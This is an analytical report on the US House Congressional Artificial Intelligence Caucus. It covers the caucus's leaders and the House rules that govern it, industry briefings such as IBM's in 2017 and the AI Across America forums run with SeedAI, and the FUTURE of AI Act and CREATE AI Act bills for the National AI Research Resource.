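# The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus as a channel for influence on AI policy

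## What the caucus is, who has led it and what House rules allow

The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus is a bipartisan group of members of the US House of Representatives who bring in outside experts, many of them from technology companies, to brief Congress on AI. It has existed in its present form since May 2017. The caucus has no vote, no budget and no power to amend bills, delay them or send them to the House floor.

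Companies that want something from Congress still have reason to take an interest in the caucus. Few members of the House know AI well and their offices are small, so a member who must take a position on an AI bill has to learn the subject from somebody. The caucus gathers members and aides who already want to learn. A company that speaks to them can describe the technology and argue about which problems deserve a law before anyone has drafted one. The caucus's leaders also write AI bills themselves, so they are worth knowing whatever the caucus does.

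Two other groups have similar names. The Senate has an AI Caucus, which had 17 members in early 2024, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *US House of Representatives launches AI Task Force* (2024). House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus (the safety caucus) on 19 November 2026, about two weeks after the midterm elections.

### Founding and purpose

John Delaney, a Democrat from Maryland, and Pete Olson, a Republican from Texas, announced the caucus on 24 May 2017. This was strictly a relaunch, because Delaney had founded an AI caucus in 2015, according to his office's *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*. The Committee on House Administration's *114th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2016) lists him as its only chair. Olson made the leadership bipartisan, but the five other members named at the launch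 (Jared Polis, Derek Kilmer, Anna Eshoo, André Carson and Debbie Dingell) were all Democrats.

The founders set up the caucus to inform policymakers about the technological, economic and social effects of AI, and to see that Americans gain as much as they can from fast progress in AI. The second aim is less neutral, since it takes fast progress as given. Delaney mentioned worries about jobs and wanted to hear from people modelling the changes to come, but he wanted to hear first from the people building AI: "Step one is hearing from those working at the cutting edge." Both purposes still appear almost word for word on the caucus's website.

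Olson gave the caucus's motto as "Educate then Legislate" in the Office of Rep. Pete Olson's *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*, a farewell statement to his co-chair. In practice the two steps overlapped. In December 2017, less than seven months after the relaunch, Delaney, Olson and three senators introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, which would have set up a federal advisory committee on AI, according to a news item archived with the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus' *Our Mission*. They introduced it as individual members because a caucus cannot introduce legislation.

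### Leaders and members

| Congress | Chairs | Vice chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | John Delaney (D), Pete Olson (R) | |
| 116th (2019–20) | Pete Olson (R), Jerry McNerney (D) | |
| 117th (2021–22) | Jerry McNerney (D), Anthony Gonzalez (R) | Anna Eshoo (D), Michael McCaul (R) |
| 118th (2023–24) | Anna Eshoo (D), Michael McCaul (R) | Don Beyer (D), Jay Obernolte (R) |
| 119th (2025–26) | Don Beyer (D), Michael McCaul (R), Jay Obernolte (R), Doris Matsui (D) | See below |

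The caucus gained vice chairs when McNerney and Gonzalez appointed Eshoo and McCaul, according to its announcement, *Congressional AI Caucus Co-Chairs Announce Vice Chairs and New Core Initiative*. The next pair were Beyer, whom DLA Piper calls co-vice chair, and Obernolte, whom Law360's *House Leaders Create Bipartisan AI Task Force* calls vice chair.

The leaders' titles since 2025 are less certain. The Committee on House Administration's *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2026), updated on 2 February 2026, lists all four current leaders under "Chair/Co-Chair(s)", and the caucus's own site presents the same four as "Our Chairs". But a July 2025 statement calls Matsui vice chair. The committee's heading is standard, so it could include vice chairs. However, the committee's *118th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2024) lists only Eshoo and McCaul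 under that heading and leaves out their two vice chairs, which is some reason to read the 2026 entry literally. The distinction matters little because House rules attach no powers to either title.

Most of the caucus's leaders gave up the post when they left the House. Delaney, Olson, McNerney, Gonzalez and Eshoo have already left, and McCaul, who announced in September 2025 that he would not run again, will leave when his term ends in January 2027. A company that builds relationships with the chairs therefore has to start again every few years. It can reduce that work by getting to know the vice chairs, since Eshoo, McCaul, Beyer and Obernolte were all vice chairs before they became chairs.

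The caucus's size is harder to establish, because the House's official lists name only officers and each caucus keeps its own membership roll. The closest thing to a measure of its reach is an attendance figure from McNerney. *AI Caucus Co-Chairs*, from GovernmentCIO Media & Research, quotes him telling a technology forum during the 116th Congress that meetings drew about 15 members on average, with staff "packed shoulder to shoulder". He was promoting the caucus when he said this. He thought 15 was high for a caucus meeting, though it is about 3 per cent of the House. The staff may be the more valuable audience, since they do much of the reading and drafting for members who don't attend.

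### What House rules allow

The caucus is a Congressional Member Organization (CMO), the House's term for a group of members that registers with the Committee on House Administration to pursue a shared aim. *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups* (Eckman, 2023), published by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, reports 408 CMOs in the 2021–22 Congress, up from 105 two decades earlier.

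The Committee on House Administration's *Congressional Member And Staff Organizations* describes how a group registers. The group sends the committee a single letter, on official letterhead, with its name, its purpose, its officers and the staff who will handle its business. At least one officer must be a member of the House. The committee then approves the request and adds the group to its public list. Registration lapses with each two-year Congress, so every group has to send a new letter.

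The group gets little in return. Members may have their own office staff help with its work, mention it in official communications and give it a section of their House websites. The group can ask for internal mail, an intranet page and a postbox. It has no legal identity and cannot employ anyone. It gets no office space and no separate website (the caucus's pages sit under Beyer's House web address). Members may not use their office allowances to fund it as a separate body, but they may spend their personal money on it.

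That leaves very little staff time. The aide whom Obernolte's office designated for the AI caucus in 2026 also handles the Advanced Air Mobility Caucus. In 2024 McCaul's aide for AI was also his aide for the Ahmadiyya Muslim Caucus. Of the 408 groups in Eckman's count, 11 held a special status that lets members pool money for shared staff, and the rest rely on part of an aide's time.

Neither a CMO nor its members may accept money, goods or services from private individuals or organisations to support the group. A technology company therefore cannot pay for the caucus's staff or lend it an office. It can still speak to the caucus, since Eckman lists talks by outside speakers among the usual activities of such groups. A company can also host its own briefing with the caucus taking part, and Delaney's office announced such an arrangement with IBM in June 2017.

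The House adopted these limits after trying looser rules. From 1979 it registered groups as Legislative Service Organizations, which could have offices, staff and pooled funds. One of them, the Democratic Study Group, had 18 full-time employees and a $1.6 million budget in 1993. In a 1977 survey, 37 per cent of House members reported relying heavily on its material. Critics complained early on that such groups could take unlimited money from lobbies, and the Committee on House Administration voted in 1981 to stop outside contributions. Complaints about missing money and late accounts continued, and in January 1995 a new Republican majority abolished the organisations. Member groups kept the briefings but lost the paid researchers who had prepared their material. Guests now probably do more of the explaining, though Eckman does not draw this conclusion.

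Unlike a caucus, a committee receives bills from the Speaker, has its own staff and budget, holds hearings and can compel witnesses to appear. Its members amend a bill line by line in a session called a markup, then vote on whether to send it to the full House. Most bills that never get that vote die. Committee hearings also leave a public record of who testified and what they said, whereas a caucus's registration letter need not list its speakers or events. Outsiders can usually learn what was said at a caucus briefing only if somebody publicised it.

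In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted agreed proposals on AI and appointed a 24-member AI Task Force, separate from the caucus, to write a report with policy recommendations. They made Obernolte its chair. DLA Piper noted that many of its members, including Eshoo and Beyer, also belonged to the caucus.

### Benefits and risks of member groups

Several of the benefits Eckman lists apply closely to AI. Members can start a group without passing a law or changing a rule. They can use it to specialise in a subject their committee seats do not cover, and to work on issues where committee jurisdiction is unclear or split, as it is for AI, which touches science funding, commerce, defence and the courts. They can also brief colleagues, draw attention to a problem and improve their standing with a particular constituency, which for a member from California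 may well include technology firms.

Eckman also lists risks that observers have raised, without testing how often any of them holds. One is that there is a caucus for nearly every cause, so membership in one signals little. Another is that caucuses compete with committees and party leaders and fragment policymaking. Two other criticisms bear directly on lobbying. Caucuses "may facilitate certain special interests in attaining undue attention", and a member who helps lead a caucus while sitting on a committee with power over the same subject can look like both an advocate and a judge. Obernolte is in that position, with seats on both the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee.

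### Why a company would lobby people who already agree with it

An account of lobbying from political science fits the caucus better than "undue attention", which suggests a company winning over members who would otherwise have opposed it. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff set out to explain why lobbyists spend much of their time with lawmakers who are already on their side. This would be a poor use of time if lobbying were mainly persuasion or a trade of favours for votes.

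Hall and Deardorff argue that lawmakers lack the time and staff to work on every issue they care about. A member may care about ten issues and have the capacity to work seriously on two. A lobbyist who supplies research, political intelligence and draft text reduces the work the member's office must do on one of them, and Hall and Deardorff call this help a legislative subsidy. Suppose an AI bill needs 200 hours of work and the member's aide can spare ten hours a week, so the bill takes 20 weeks. If a trade association's material replaces 120 of those hours, it takes eight. The member's views have not changed, but the bill gets written and something else on the member's list waits.

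The caucus seems well suited to lobbying. Its members chose to join, so a lobbyist can tell who is interested, and the aides who do its work have other jobs. The ban on private support stops a company from subsidising the caucus as an organisation, but it does not stop a lobbyist from sending a memo or draft amendment to a caucus member's office.

*Bridging the Information Gap* (2013), by Nils Ringe and Jennifer Nicoll Victor with Christopher Carman, uses network analysis and interviews to study how such information spreads through caucuses in Congress and their counterparts in the European Parliament. Parties and committees sort lawmakers into fixed groups whose members already hear much the same things. Caucuses cut across both, so they create ties between offices that would otherwise have little contact, and those ties carry information the offices would not have had. On this account,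 a briefing can reach well beyond the people in the room. However, the finding concerns how information spreads, and an office can receive a great deal of it without the lawmaker changing any votes.

### Access and influence

Access is a chance to put information or requests to members of Congress or their staff. Influence is a change in what Congress does that would not have happened without that access. An invitation or a list of speakers is enough to establish access, but establishing influence requires a judgement about what Congress would have done otherwise. That judgement is harder under the subsidy theory, because a lobbyist who helps an ally may change how much the ally gets done but does not change the ally's mind.

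It is also hard to tell whether a company's influence came through the caucus. Suppose a company speaks at a caucus briefing and a provision it wanted appears in a bill six months later. The sponsor may have picked up the idea at the briefing or held it for years. Or the company's lobbyist may have delivered the text in a private meeting that would have happened without the caucus. In that last case, the company influenced the bill, but the caucus played no part.

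## Industry briefings and forums, from IBM in 2017 to AI Across America

IBM's dealings with the caucus in June 2017 are an early example of that problem. The company hosted the caucus's first briefing on 28 June and put its arguments to Congress directly in the same week.

### The IBM briefing

John Delaney appeared with David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson AI business, and Dean Garfield, president of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members included Google, Facebook and Apple. All three played down the risk of mass unemployment, according to The Hill's *Lawmakers prepare for forthcoming effects of AI on the economy*. Delaney called the idea that AI would leave people without jobs "not well founded". Kenny expected AI to do far more good than harm. Garfield said ITI would be happy to help educate Congress about AI, the kind of help Hall and Deardorff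 call a legislative subsidy. The press reported what the speakers told journalists, so it is less clear what members and their aides heard in the room.

Kenny had set out IBM's position a day earlier in an open letter to Congress. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM Watson SVP to Congress* quotes him rejecting "dystopian views" of job losses and AI overlords. The letter also opposed two policies then under discussion, a robot tax to discourage companies from replacing workers with machines and a universal basic income to guarantee everyone a minimum income. Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* reported that Kenny called them "short term cop-outs". He thought the real problem was a shortage of workers with the skills to use AI, and that the solution was an education system that valued skills over degrees. Futurism's *IBM is Challenging Congress's Apocalyptic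 Perceptions of AI* described the company's activity that week as lobbying.

Delaney shared IBM's optimism but not all of its conclusions. He told reporters that anyone who expected a lot of disruption, and wanted the government to manage it, would "need to find some revenues to pay for that". He was referring to the robot tax that Kenny had just dismissed. He thought it was more realistic in the short term to support wages in jobs that society needs but the market pays badly. He also compared AI to globalisation, which he thought was good overall but had hurt people whom the government did too little to help.

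He went further on transparency, saying that Congress might have to legislate if industry did not do enough to explain how its algorithms reached decisions. Kenny agreed that AI "cannot be a blackbox" and said that IBM had built Watson so that it could always show how it had reached a conclusion. If that was true, IBM would have spent less than its competitors to comply with a transparency law.

IBM gained access, but it is much harder to show that it changed Delaney's mind. He was a former chief executive who believed that innovation "should always be encouraged", as he wrote in a column for The Hill, *Time to get smart on artificial intelligence*. IBM also did not need the caucus to reach Congress, since Kenny addressed his letter to all of it. The caucus gave Kenny an interested audience and a friendly congressman beside him in front of the press.

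### The FUTURE of AI Act

At the briefing Delaney said it was too early to consider many legislative options. But in October he told NPR (2017) that he and Pete Olson were working on a bill for a federal advisory committee, and that he wanted government departments to report their best guesses about AI's effects on financial markets, weapons and employment. The two men introduced the FUTURE of AI Act in the House on 12 December 2017.

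The U.S. House of Representatives' *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* would have required the Commerce Secretary to set up the committee and appoint its 19 voting members. Six would have come from private industry, six from civil society, five from universities or research and two from labour organisations. The committee could have held hearings and made recommendations but would have had no power to regulate. It would have had 540 days to report to the Secretary and Congress, and the Secretary would then have had 90 days to send Congress recommendations.

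Parts of the bill suited IBM. The committee would have advised on retraining and technical education, and the bill's list of priorities began with investment and competitiveness. The bill did not propose a robot tax, a basic income or a transparency requirement. But it also included questions that a company trying to avoid scrutiny from Congress would not have written. The committee was to study whether automation would destroy jobs, how to remove bias from algorithms, and whether AI was outpacing consumer protection law, and to advise on who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law.

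One clause would have let the advisory committee accept private donations for up to half of its annual spending. That would have given companies an opening they do not have with the caucus, which, as a CMO, may not accept any.

Delaney said in Bloomberg Law's *Tech on the Hill with Rep. John Delaney* that his reason for the bill was that Japan, China and Canada had national AI strategies and the United States did not, which "struck me as a huge problem". That reason doesn't depend on any influence from IBM, but it doesn't rule it out.

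The House referred the bill to six committees, and LegiScan's *US HB4625* lists it as having died without getting past introduction. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 later set up a closely similar body, the National AI Advisory Committee, whose members the Commerce Secretary appointed. The similarity does not establish that Delaney and Olson's bill led to the later law. Delaney had left Congress by then, and he went on to co-chair an AI commission for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby.

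### AI Across America

The caucus's best-documented project is AI Across America, a series of forums it ran with SeedAI, a Washington nonprofit. The stated aim was to spread AI education, training and research to more of the country. SeedAI's founder, Austin Carson, listed the first year's four locations in *Written Comments* to a Senate forum on AI in 2023.

| Date | Place | Hosts named in publicity | Named participants |
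|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2022 | Palo Alto | The caucus, SeedAI, Stanford's AI institute | Anna Eshoo; people from 14 companies and two other organisations |
| 4 August 2022 | Chicago | SeedAI, the caucus, TheBridge, Rep. Robin Kelly | Kelly; Erwin Gianchandani (National Science Foundation); Tyrance Billingsley (Black Tech Street); Will Hurd (OpenAI board member) |
| Late 2022 | Houston | SeedAI, the caucus | Carson and Michael McCaul promoted it; speakers unclear |
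| Unclear | Washington | SeedAI, the caucus | Unclear |

The Palo Alto event gave companies the most obvious access. TheBridge, a networking group for people in technology and politics, advertised it as a conversation with Eshoo, then a vice chair of the caucus, and with organisations that included Google, Meta, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, Palantir and Scale AI. The only non-companies listed were Black in AI and the California College of the Arts. The group discussions were off the record. One of the five topics was "Enabling AI in the Public Sector", and several of the companies sell to the government.

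Carson said the Stanford event in TheBridge's *AI Across America* looked at what the technology industry had got right and wrong, while the Chicago event, on the city's South Side, started from the experience of residents. The advertised speakers in Chicago included a federal science official and the founder of a group that promotes Black participation in technology, but also an OpenAI board member.

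Carson and McCaul wrote about the Houston forum in a joint newspaper column, InnovationMap's *Now is the time to plan for the future*. They presented it as a chance to form partnerships and draw on money from the recently passed CHIPS and Science Act, and noted that Houston was near McCaul's district. A local event gives a member something to show constituents, and Carson has advised others to exploit this. In a talk to public affairs staff, Quorum's *Building AI Across America* (2022), he told them never to underestimate a constituent connection, and to find people in the district already doing what the member would want to do.

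Besides partnering with the caucus on events, SeedAI worked with it and the federal task force on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to explore a shared national infrastructure for AI development, according to Carson's comments to the Senate. This gave an outside group a part in developing a policy that the caucus's leaders later tried to put into law.

The caucus also helped plan a public test of AI models at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, according to Denzel Wilson of SeedAI (*Testimony of Denzel Wilson*, 2024). Other partners included the White House science office and the National Science Foundation. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and three other companies gave access to models, and 2,244 people tried to make them fail. Unlike a briefing to a member of Congress, the event subjected the companies' products to outside scrutiny.

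### SeedAI's founder and funding

Carson spent about six and a half years as a congressional aide, finishing as legislative director to McCaul, who was a vice chair of the caucus by the time it announced AI Across America. Carson then led TechFreedom, a technology policy nonprofit, and later set up and ran Nvidia's government affairs office in Washington, according to the Wilson Center's *Austin Carson*. He founded SeedAI in 2021.

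Carson was unusually frank in his 2022 talk about how this work produces results. He recommended that organisations "invest in the coordination entity", such as the AI caucus, and add real value instead of holding a meeting and offering to be "a resource". He said a group that does the groundwork early enough can "get ahead of lobbying", because "the process runs after that". Lobbying made up around 3 per cent of his own work, by his estimate. He also thought that small legal provisions, such as those specifying which agencies a programme involves or how they test a system, could matter a great deal in a young field. If he is right, lobbying disclosures will not capture much of the influence that groups like his have, since most of their work happens before there is a bill to lobby on.

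SeedAI's revenue grew from $87,380 in 2021 to $203,000 in 2022, when the forums began, according to tax data in Siviq's *Seedai Inc*. It then rose to about $1.5 million in 2023 and $2.6 million in 2024. The public versions of the tax filings omit donors' names, but they show that a launch event in 2021 brought in $50,000. They also show that SeedAI owed $411,669 to its own officers or directors at the end of 2024, but don't identify the lenders.

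SeedAI's largest donor on record is a foundation, Open Philanthropy. The foundation's *SeedAI — General Support* (2025) describes a grant of $1,610,178 in March 2025, made under its programme on risks from advanced AI. The grant is for general support, including SeedAI's policy work on testing AI systems. It came almost three years after the first forum, so it cannot have paid for AI Across America's first year.

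No corporate donor to SeedAI is documented by name, and the filings don't show whether it had any. SeedAI does have other ties to companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was its secretary from its first filing through its 2024 return, according to Siviq. Carson told the Senate that SeedAI had "partnered with a variety of leading AI companies".

SeedAI relies on AI companies for models, speakers and at least one board member, but it is not an industry front and seems to have its own agenda. Carson said he founded it partly because he feared that a few companies and places would capture AI's benefits. It has given small grants to community colleges, and it wants publicly funded computing for researchers who cannot afford their own. Carson also favours outside audits of advanced models. Companies may dislike some of this and profit from the rest. Public computing requires chips, for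 example, and Carson estimated in 2022 that Nvidia's platform powered 80 to 90 per cent of AI training.

SeedAI can also bring companies and lawmakers together without the caucus. One of its programmes at the South by Southwest festival, described in SeedAI's *Hack Future*, featured Senator Mike Rounds and Representative Ted Lieu alongside senior people from Anthropic, Meta, Salesforce and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The caucus may have mattered more in 2022, when SeedAI was a year old and had little money, because an official partner would have made it easier to attract both lawmakers and companies.

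### How private groups can host events

The ban on private support for a CMO does not prevent this, because the rules depend on who runs the event. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) requires a House office to plan and pay for its own events. The office may not accept food or organising help from a company, and it generally has to pay to use private premises. A company can still speak as a guest if the office keeps full control of the programme.

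A private group plans, staffs and pays for its own event. Members of Congress may speak, serve as honorary chairs or sign invitations on the group's stationery, and the invitation may say the event is "in cooperation with" them. Their aides may not help organise it, and attendees should be able to tell who the host is.

In a House Ethics Committee example close to the caucus's situation, a trade association offers to "sponsor" a CMO by supplying staff and hosting weekly breakfasts on its behalf. The members must refuse. But the association may hold its own reception for the CMO if it sends the invitations itself and does not call the reception a CMO function. According to the committee's *FAQs About Official and Outside Organizations*, a House office can also book a room in a House building for an outside group's event, as long as the group does the rest of the work. So a company cannot pay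 for a caucus briefing, but it can pay for its own briefing on the same subject and hold it in the same building with the same members.

IBM's events fit this model, since Delaney wrote that IBM had organised them and that the caucus had taken part. AI Across America is a less clear fit. The manual says that official and unofficial organisations "may not co-sponsor events or jointly undertake any activities", yet TheBridge's invitation named the caucus as a host of the Palo Alto forum, together with SeedAI and Stanford, and McCaul and Carson called the whole project a "collaboration". This does not establish a breach, because publicity can be loosely worded and does not settle who organised and paid for the forums. But the manual also requires it to be clear which host is responsible, and the invitation did not make that clear. The House has since let members' offices co-sponsor some constituent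 events with charities, but *US House Members May Now Officially Co-Sponsor Certain Events with Private Entities* notes that the change does not cover CMOs.

### Other briefings

The caucus has held more briefings than these. Delaney wrote in 2017 that specialists and policymakers from Europe and the United States had briefed it, and Jerry McNerney described well-attended meetings in the 116th Congress. Neither gave dates or named the speakers.

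The Congressional AI Caucus's *Media* page, archived in 2020, has press statements, news articles and a video but no list of briefings. The caucus's current home page gives its mission and four leaders but lists no events. To find out who briefed the caucus between 2018 and 2021, or since 2023, researchers have to look for announcements by the hosts. These tend to over-represent organisations that wanted publicity, and researchers can't use them to work out what share of the caucus's speakers came from industry.

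### Does Congress need the help?

Delaney defended the briefings by arguing that Congress was "largely uninformed" about AI and might otherwise pass irrelevant or extreme laws. This is a good argument, because people who build AI systems know things about them that congressional aides do not, and refusing to hear from them would make laws worse. Carson remembered being the AI specialist in McCaul's office and feeling embarrassed by how little he knew compared with real experts.

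The caucus says it also hears from academics and officials, and the forums partly support this. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, helped host the first, and a National Science Foundation official was due to speak at the second. But companies far outnumbered everyone else on the Palo Alto list. There are also ways to learn about AI without a company as host. HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes a three-day course scheduled for August 2026.

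The defence is weakest when a briefing moves from technology to policy. Kenny was well placed to explain what Watson could do, but running an AI business gave him no special authority on whether the government should tax automation or guarantee people an income. Those questions depend on who should bear the costs of lost jobs. A labour economist or trade unionist would have had at least as much to contribute, and the press reports of the IBM briefing do not mention one.

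## The CREATE AI Act and the National AI Research Resource

The caucus's leaders have worked together most closely on the CREATE AI Act, a bill that would make the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) permanent. NAIRR is a shared supply of computing power, data and AI tools for researchers. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university science, has run it as a pilot since January 2024.

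Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of data. A few large companies can pay for these, but universities mostly can't. Jay Obernolte told the House Science Committee in June 2026 that he worried advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). University researchers usually publish what they find, and they can test a company's models without working for it.

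### From task force to pilot

Anna Eshoo introduced a bill for a NAIRR task force in 2020, when she was a member of the caucus but not yet an officer. Congress included it in the annual defence bill, which became law in January 2021. The task force brought together experts from universities, government and industry to plan a national research cloud, according to Barnabi (2023), in *AI Caucus introduces legislation to 'spur groundbreaking scientific research'*. Industry therefore helped design NAIRR before the caucus's leaders introduced their bill. The task force published its final report in January 2023, and SeedAI hosted a launch event for it. Carson later gave the Senate the report's cost estimate of $2.6 billion over six years.

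NSF started the pilot a year after the report. By October 2025 it involved 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years.

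Some of the trade press dates NAIRR too late. Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025) and MeriTalk (2025) say that President Biden's executive order on AI first mandated it. Biden signed that order in October 2023, nine months after the task force reported and three months after the caucus's leaders introduced their bill. The order led to the pilot, but the planning began with section 5106 of the 2021 defence law, which the Senate AI Caucus' *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* lists among its own accomplishments. That section set up only the task force, so no law yet establishes NAIRR itself. ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource* points out that the pilot continued after President Trump revoked the executive order. But a future NSF director could end it without asking Congress, which the bill's sponsors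 want to prevent.

### What the bill would set up

The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) would make the director of the White House science office chair of a steering subcommittee of federal agencies. The subcommittee would approve NAIRR's operating plan, review its budget and measure its performance each year. NSF would set up an office with at least three full-time employees, and that office would hold a competition to choose a nongovernmental organisation to operate NAIRR. The operator would do most of the daily work, such as running the online portal, training users and arranging the supply of computing.

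Researchers, teachers and students in the United States could use NAIRR if they belonged to a university, a nonprofit, a federal agency, a federally funded research centre or a small business that had received federal money. Large companies would not qualify, although the heads of NSF and the White House science office could add other kinds of organisation. The bill would bar anyone who works for the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Users would get some access free and might have to pay for more.

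If Congress provided the money, NAIRR would have to offer:

- computing power, including services from commercial cloud providers
- open-source software, and an interface through which researchers could use existing AI models
- datasets and teaching materials
- testbeds for measuring how AI systems perform

A "significant percentage" of the computing would have to go to projects mainly about safety, security, privacy, ethics or other matters of public interest. Those projects would get priority whenever demand exceeded supply.

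Companies could sell or donate services to NAIRR and sit on its advisory committees, which would draw members from government, the private sector, universities and public interest groups. NSF's office would work with these committees, where relevant, on choosing the operator and overseeing how NAIRR used its computing. The bill exempts the committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires open meetings and a balanced membership. A committee seat would probably give a company more influence over NAIRR than caucus briefings would.

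### How the text changed

The 2025 bill shares much of its wording with the U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023), a draft dated nine days before Eshoo introduced the original bill. The main differences are about money and political language.

| | 2023 draft | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Private contributions | Allows contributions in kind | Also allows donations of cash, services and personal property |
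| Federal funding | Authorises no specific amount | Authorises no specific amount |
| User fees | Allows them | Allows them, and lets NAIRR keep the money |
| First stated purpose | "Safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI research | Cutting-edge research and "strategic development" of AI capabilities |
| Outreach | To groups historically underrepresented in science and technology | To increase participation in science and technology |
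| Ethics reviews | Cover civil rights and civil liberties | Leave them out |

The changes in wording probably reflect the change of president, since the Trump administration opposed diversity programmes and preferred to talk about AI leadership. The editing was not thorough, as "civil rights and civil liberties" still appears in a heading above provisions that no longer mention either.

The donations clause is a single sentence. It permits donations, but what NAIRR must offer still depends on Congress appropriating money. Obernolte and Don Beyer went further than the text when they presented the clause as a way to build NAIRR "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure", as did MeriTalk when it reported that NAIRR would run on donations instead of new federal funding.

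The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university computer science departments and industrial laboratories, was uneasy about the plan. Its *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) argued that donations were unlikely to make up for missing federal money, and that NSF would then have to cut something else to pay for NAIRR. CRA blamed the 2025 budget climate for the lack of a funding figure, but the 2023 draft had no figure either. Because Congress appropriates funds separately, an authorised amount would not have guaranteed any money, but it would have given supporters a number to hold Congress to.

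The clause also sets no limit on how much a company can give, whereas the FUTURE of AI Act would have capped donations to its advisory committee. The 2025 bill would require NAIRR to publish the categories of its sources, but not necessarily the names of donors.

### Progress in Congress

Eshoo, Michael McCaul, Beyer and Obernolte, the caucus's chairs and vice chairs at the time, introduced H.R. 5077 on 28 July 2023. Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young, Cory Booker and Mike Rounds introduced a Senate companion. The Senate Commerce Committee approved its version on 31 July 2024, and the House Science Committee approved the House version on 11 September. Axios reported that the bill was then ready for a floor vote in both chambers, but the House never held one. According to BillTrack50's *US HR5077*, the bill had 69 sponsors, 57 of them Democrats, and died when that Congress ended on 3 January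 2025.

Obernolte and Beyer introduced the new version, H.R. 2385, on 26 March 2025. Obernolte soon said he was "really optimistic" that it would become law, but it waited 15 months for a committee vote. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. Before the vote, the committee adopted a substitute from Obernolte that replaced the whole text, and described the changes as conforming and technical. The 2025 bill did need some repair, since it defined NAIRR by referring to a subsection that did not exist. The committee also accepted an amendment from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, to make NAIRR's resources work with one another.

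The same four senators reintroduced the companion bill on 29 April 2026. As of 2 September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB2385* listed no House action after the committee vote. The bill will expire in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. CRA expected that it would need to pass as part of a larger package, as the task force bill did in the 2021 defence law.

In September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre for NAIRR, run by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch puts the award at $35 million over five years. The centre will build the portal, support users and coordinate suppliers, all jobs the bill gives to the operator. Much of what the caucus's leaders asked for is happening without their bill, but the bill would still add a legal duty to maintain NAIRR, as well as formal oversight and rules on who can use it.

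### Who endorsed it

Microsoft, Anthropic, SeedAI and two technology trade groups, ITI and TechNet, supported the 2023 bill, according to Barnabi. The list of supporters also included NSF, the agency that would run NAIRR. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) names OpenAI, Google, IBM and ITI, as well as the Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit that wanted strict regulation of advanced AI.

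The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists only three endorsers of the 2025 bill: ITI, SeedAI and IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, also endorsed it, according to MacKenzie's *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*. ITI, SeedAI, the IT services company Cognizant and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, endorsed the Senate version.

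The committee's 2026 list omits the individual AI companies that appeared on the earlier lists. This may mean little, since ITI represents many large technology companies and such lists are rarely complete. It is more telling that AI companies and groups that want to regulate them could support the same bill. NAIRR would put no new duties on the companies, so they gave up almost nothing by endorsing it.

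### What companies stand to gain

The task force's budget averages about $433 million a year, much of which would presumably go on computing. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, would benefit whether NAIRR used university supercomputers or commercial clouds. Cloud companies would benefit only from computing that NAIRR rented rather than bought, but the bill requires it to offer some commercial cloud services. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could supply the models that researchers use.

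These sums would be modest for the largest firms, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google each take in tens of billions of dollars a year from cloud computing. They are also hypothetical, because neither version of the bill authorised any money. NSF's award for the operations centre comes to $7 million a year, less than 2 per cent of the task force's annual figure. The two amounts are not directly comparable, because the centre coordinates computing that others supply, but NSF is starting on a much smaller scale than Carson wanted.

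If NAIRR relies on donations, companies would benefit differently. Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the pilot's partners, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026). A cloud company that gives researchers credits worth $10 million at its normal prices would spend far less than that if the credits use machines that would otherwise sit idle. Graduate students learn the company's tools and may keep using them when they start companies or take jobs. The company can also cite the gift when it talks to Congress about AI.

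NAIRR could also hurt the companies that support it. Obernolte promoted the 2023 bill as a way to help small technology firms develop AI, and some of those firms would compete with NAIRR's donors. A large company might therefore prefer a small NAIRR that depends on its donations over a large one with public money and its own computers, so endorsers' positions on funding matter as well as their support for the bill.

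### Would NAIRR reduce dependence on large companies?

In 2021, while the task force was still working, the AI Now Institute and Data and Society, two organisations that study technology's effects on society, objected that a shared resource could deepen researchers' dependence on large cloud firms. Few companies own enough computing for advanced AI, so a government that wants to move quickly will be tempted to rent from them. Researchers then build their work around those companies' tools and find it hard to leave. The public money goes to the firms that already have the most power, although it was meant to spread power more widely.

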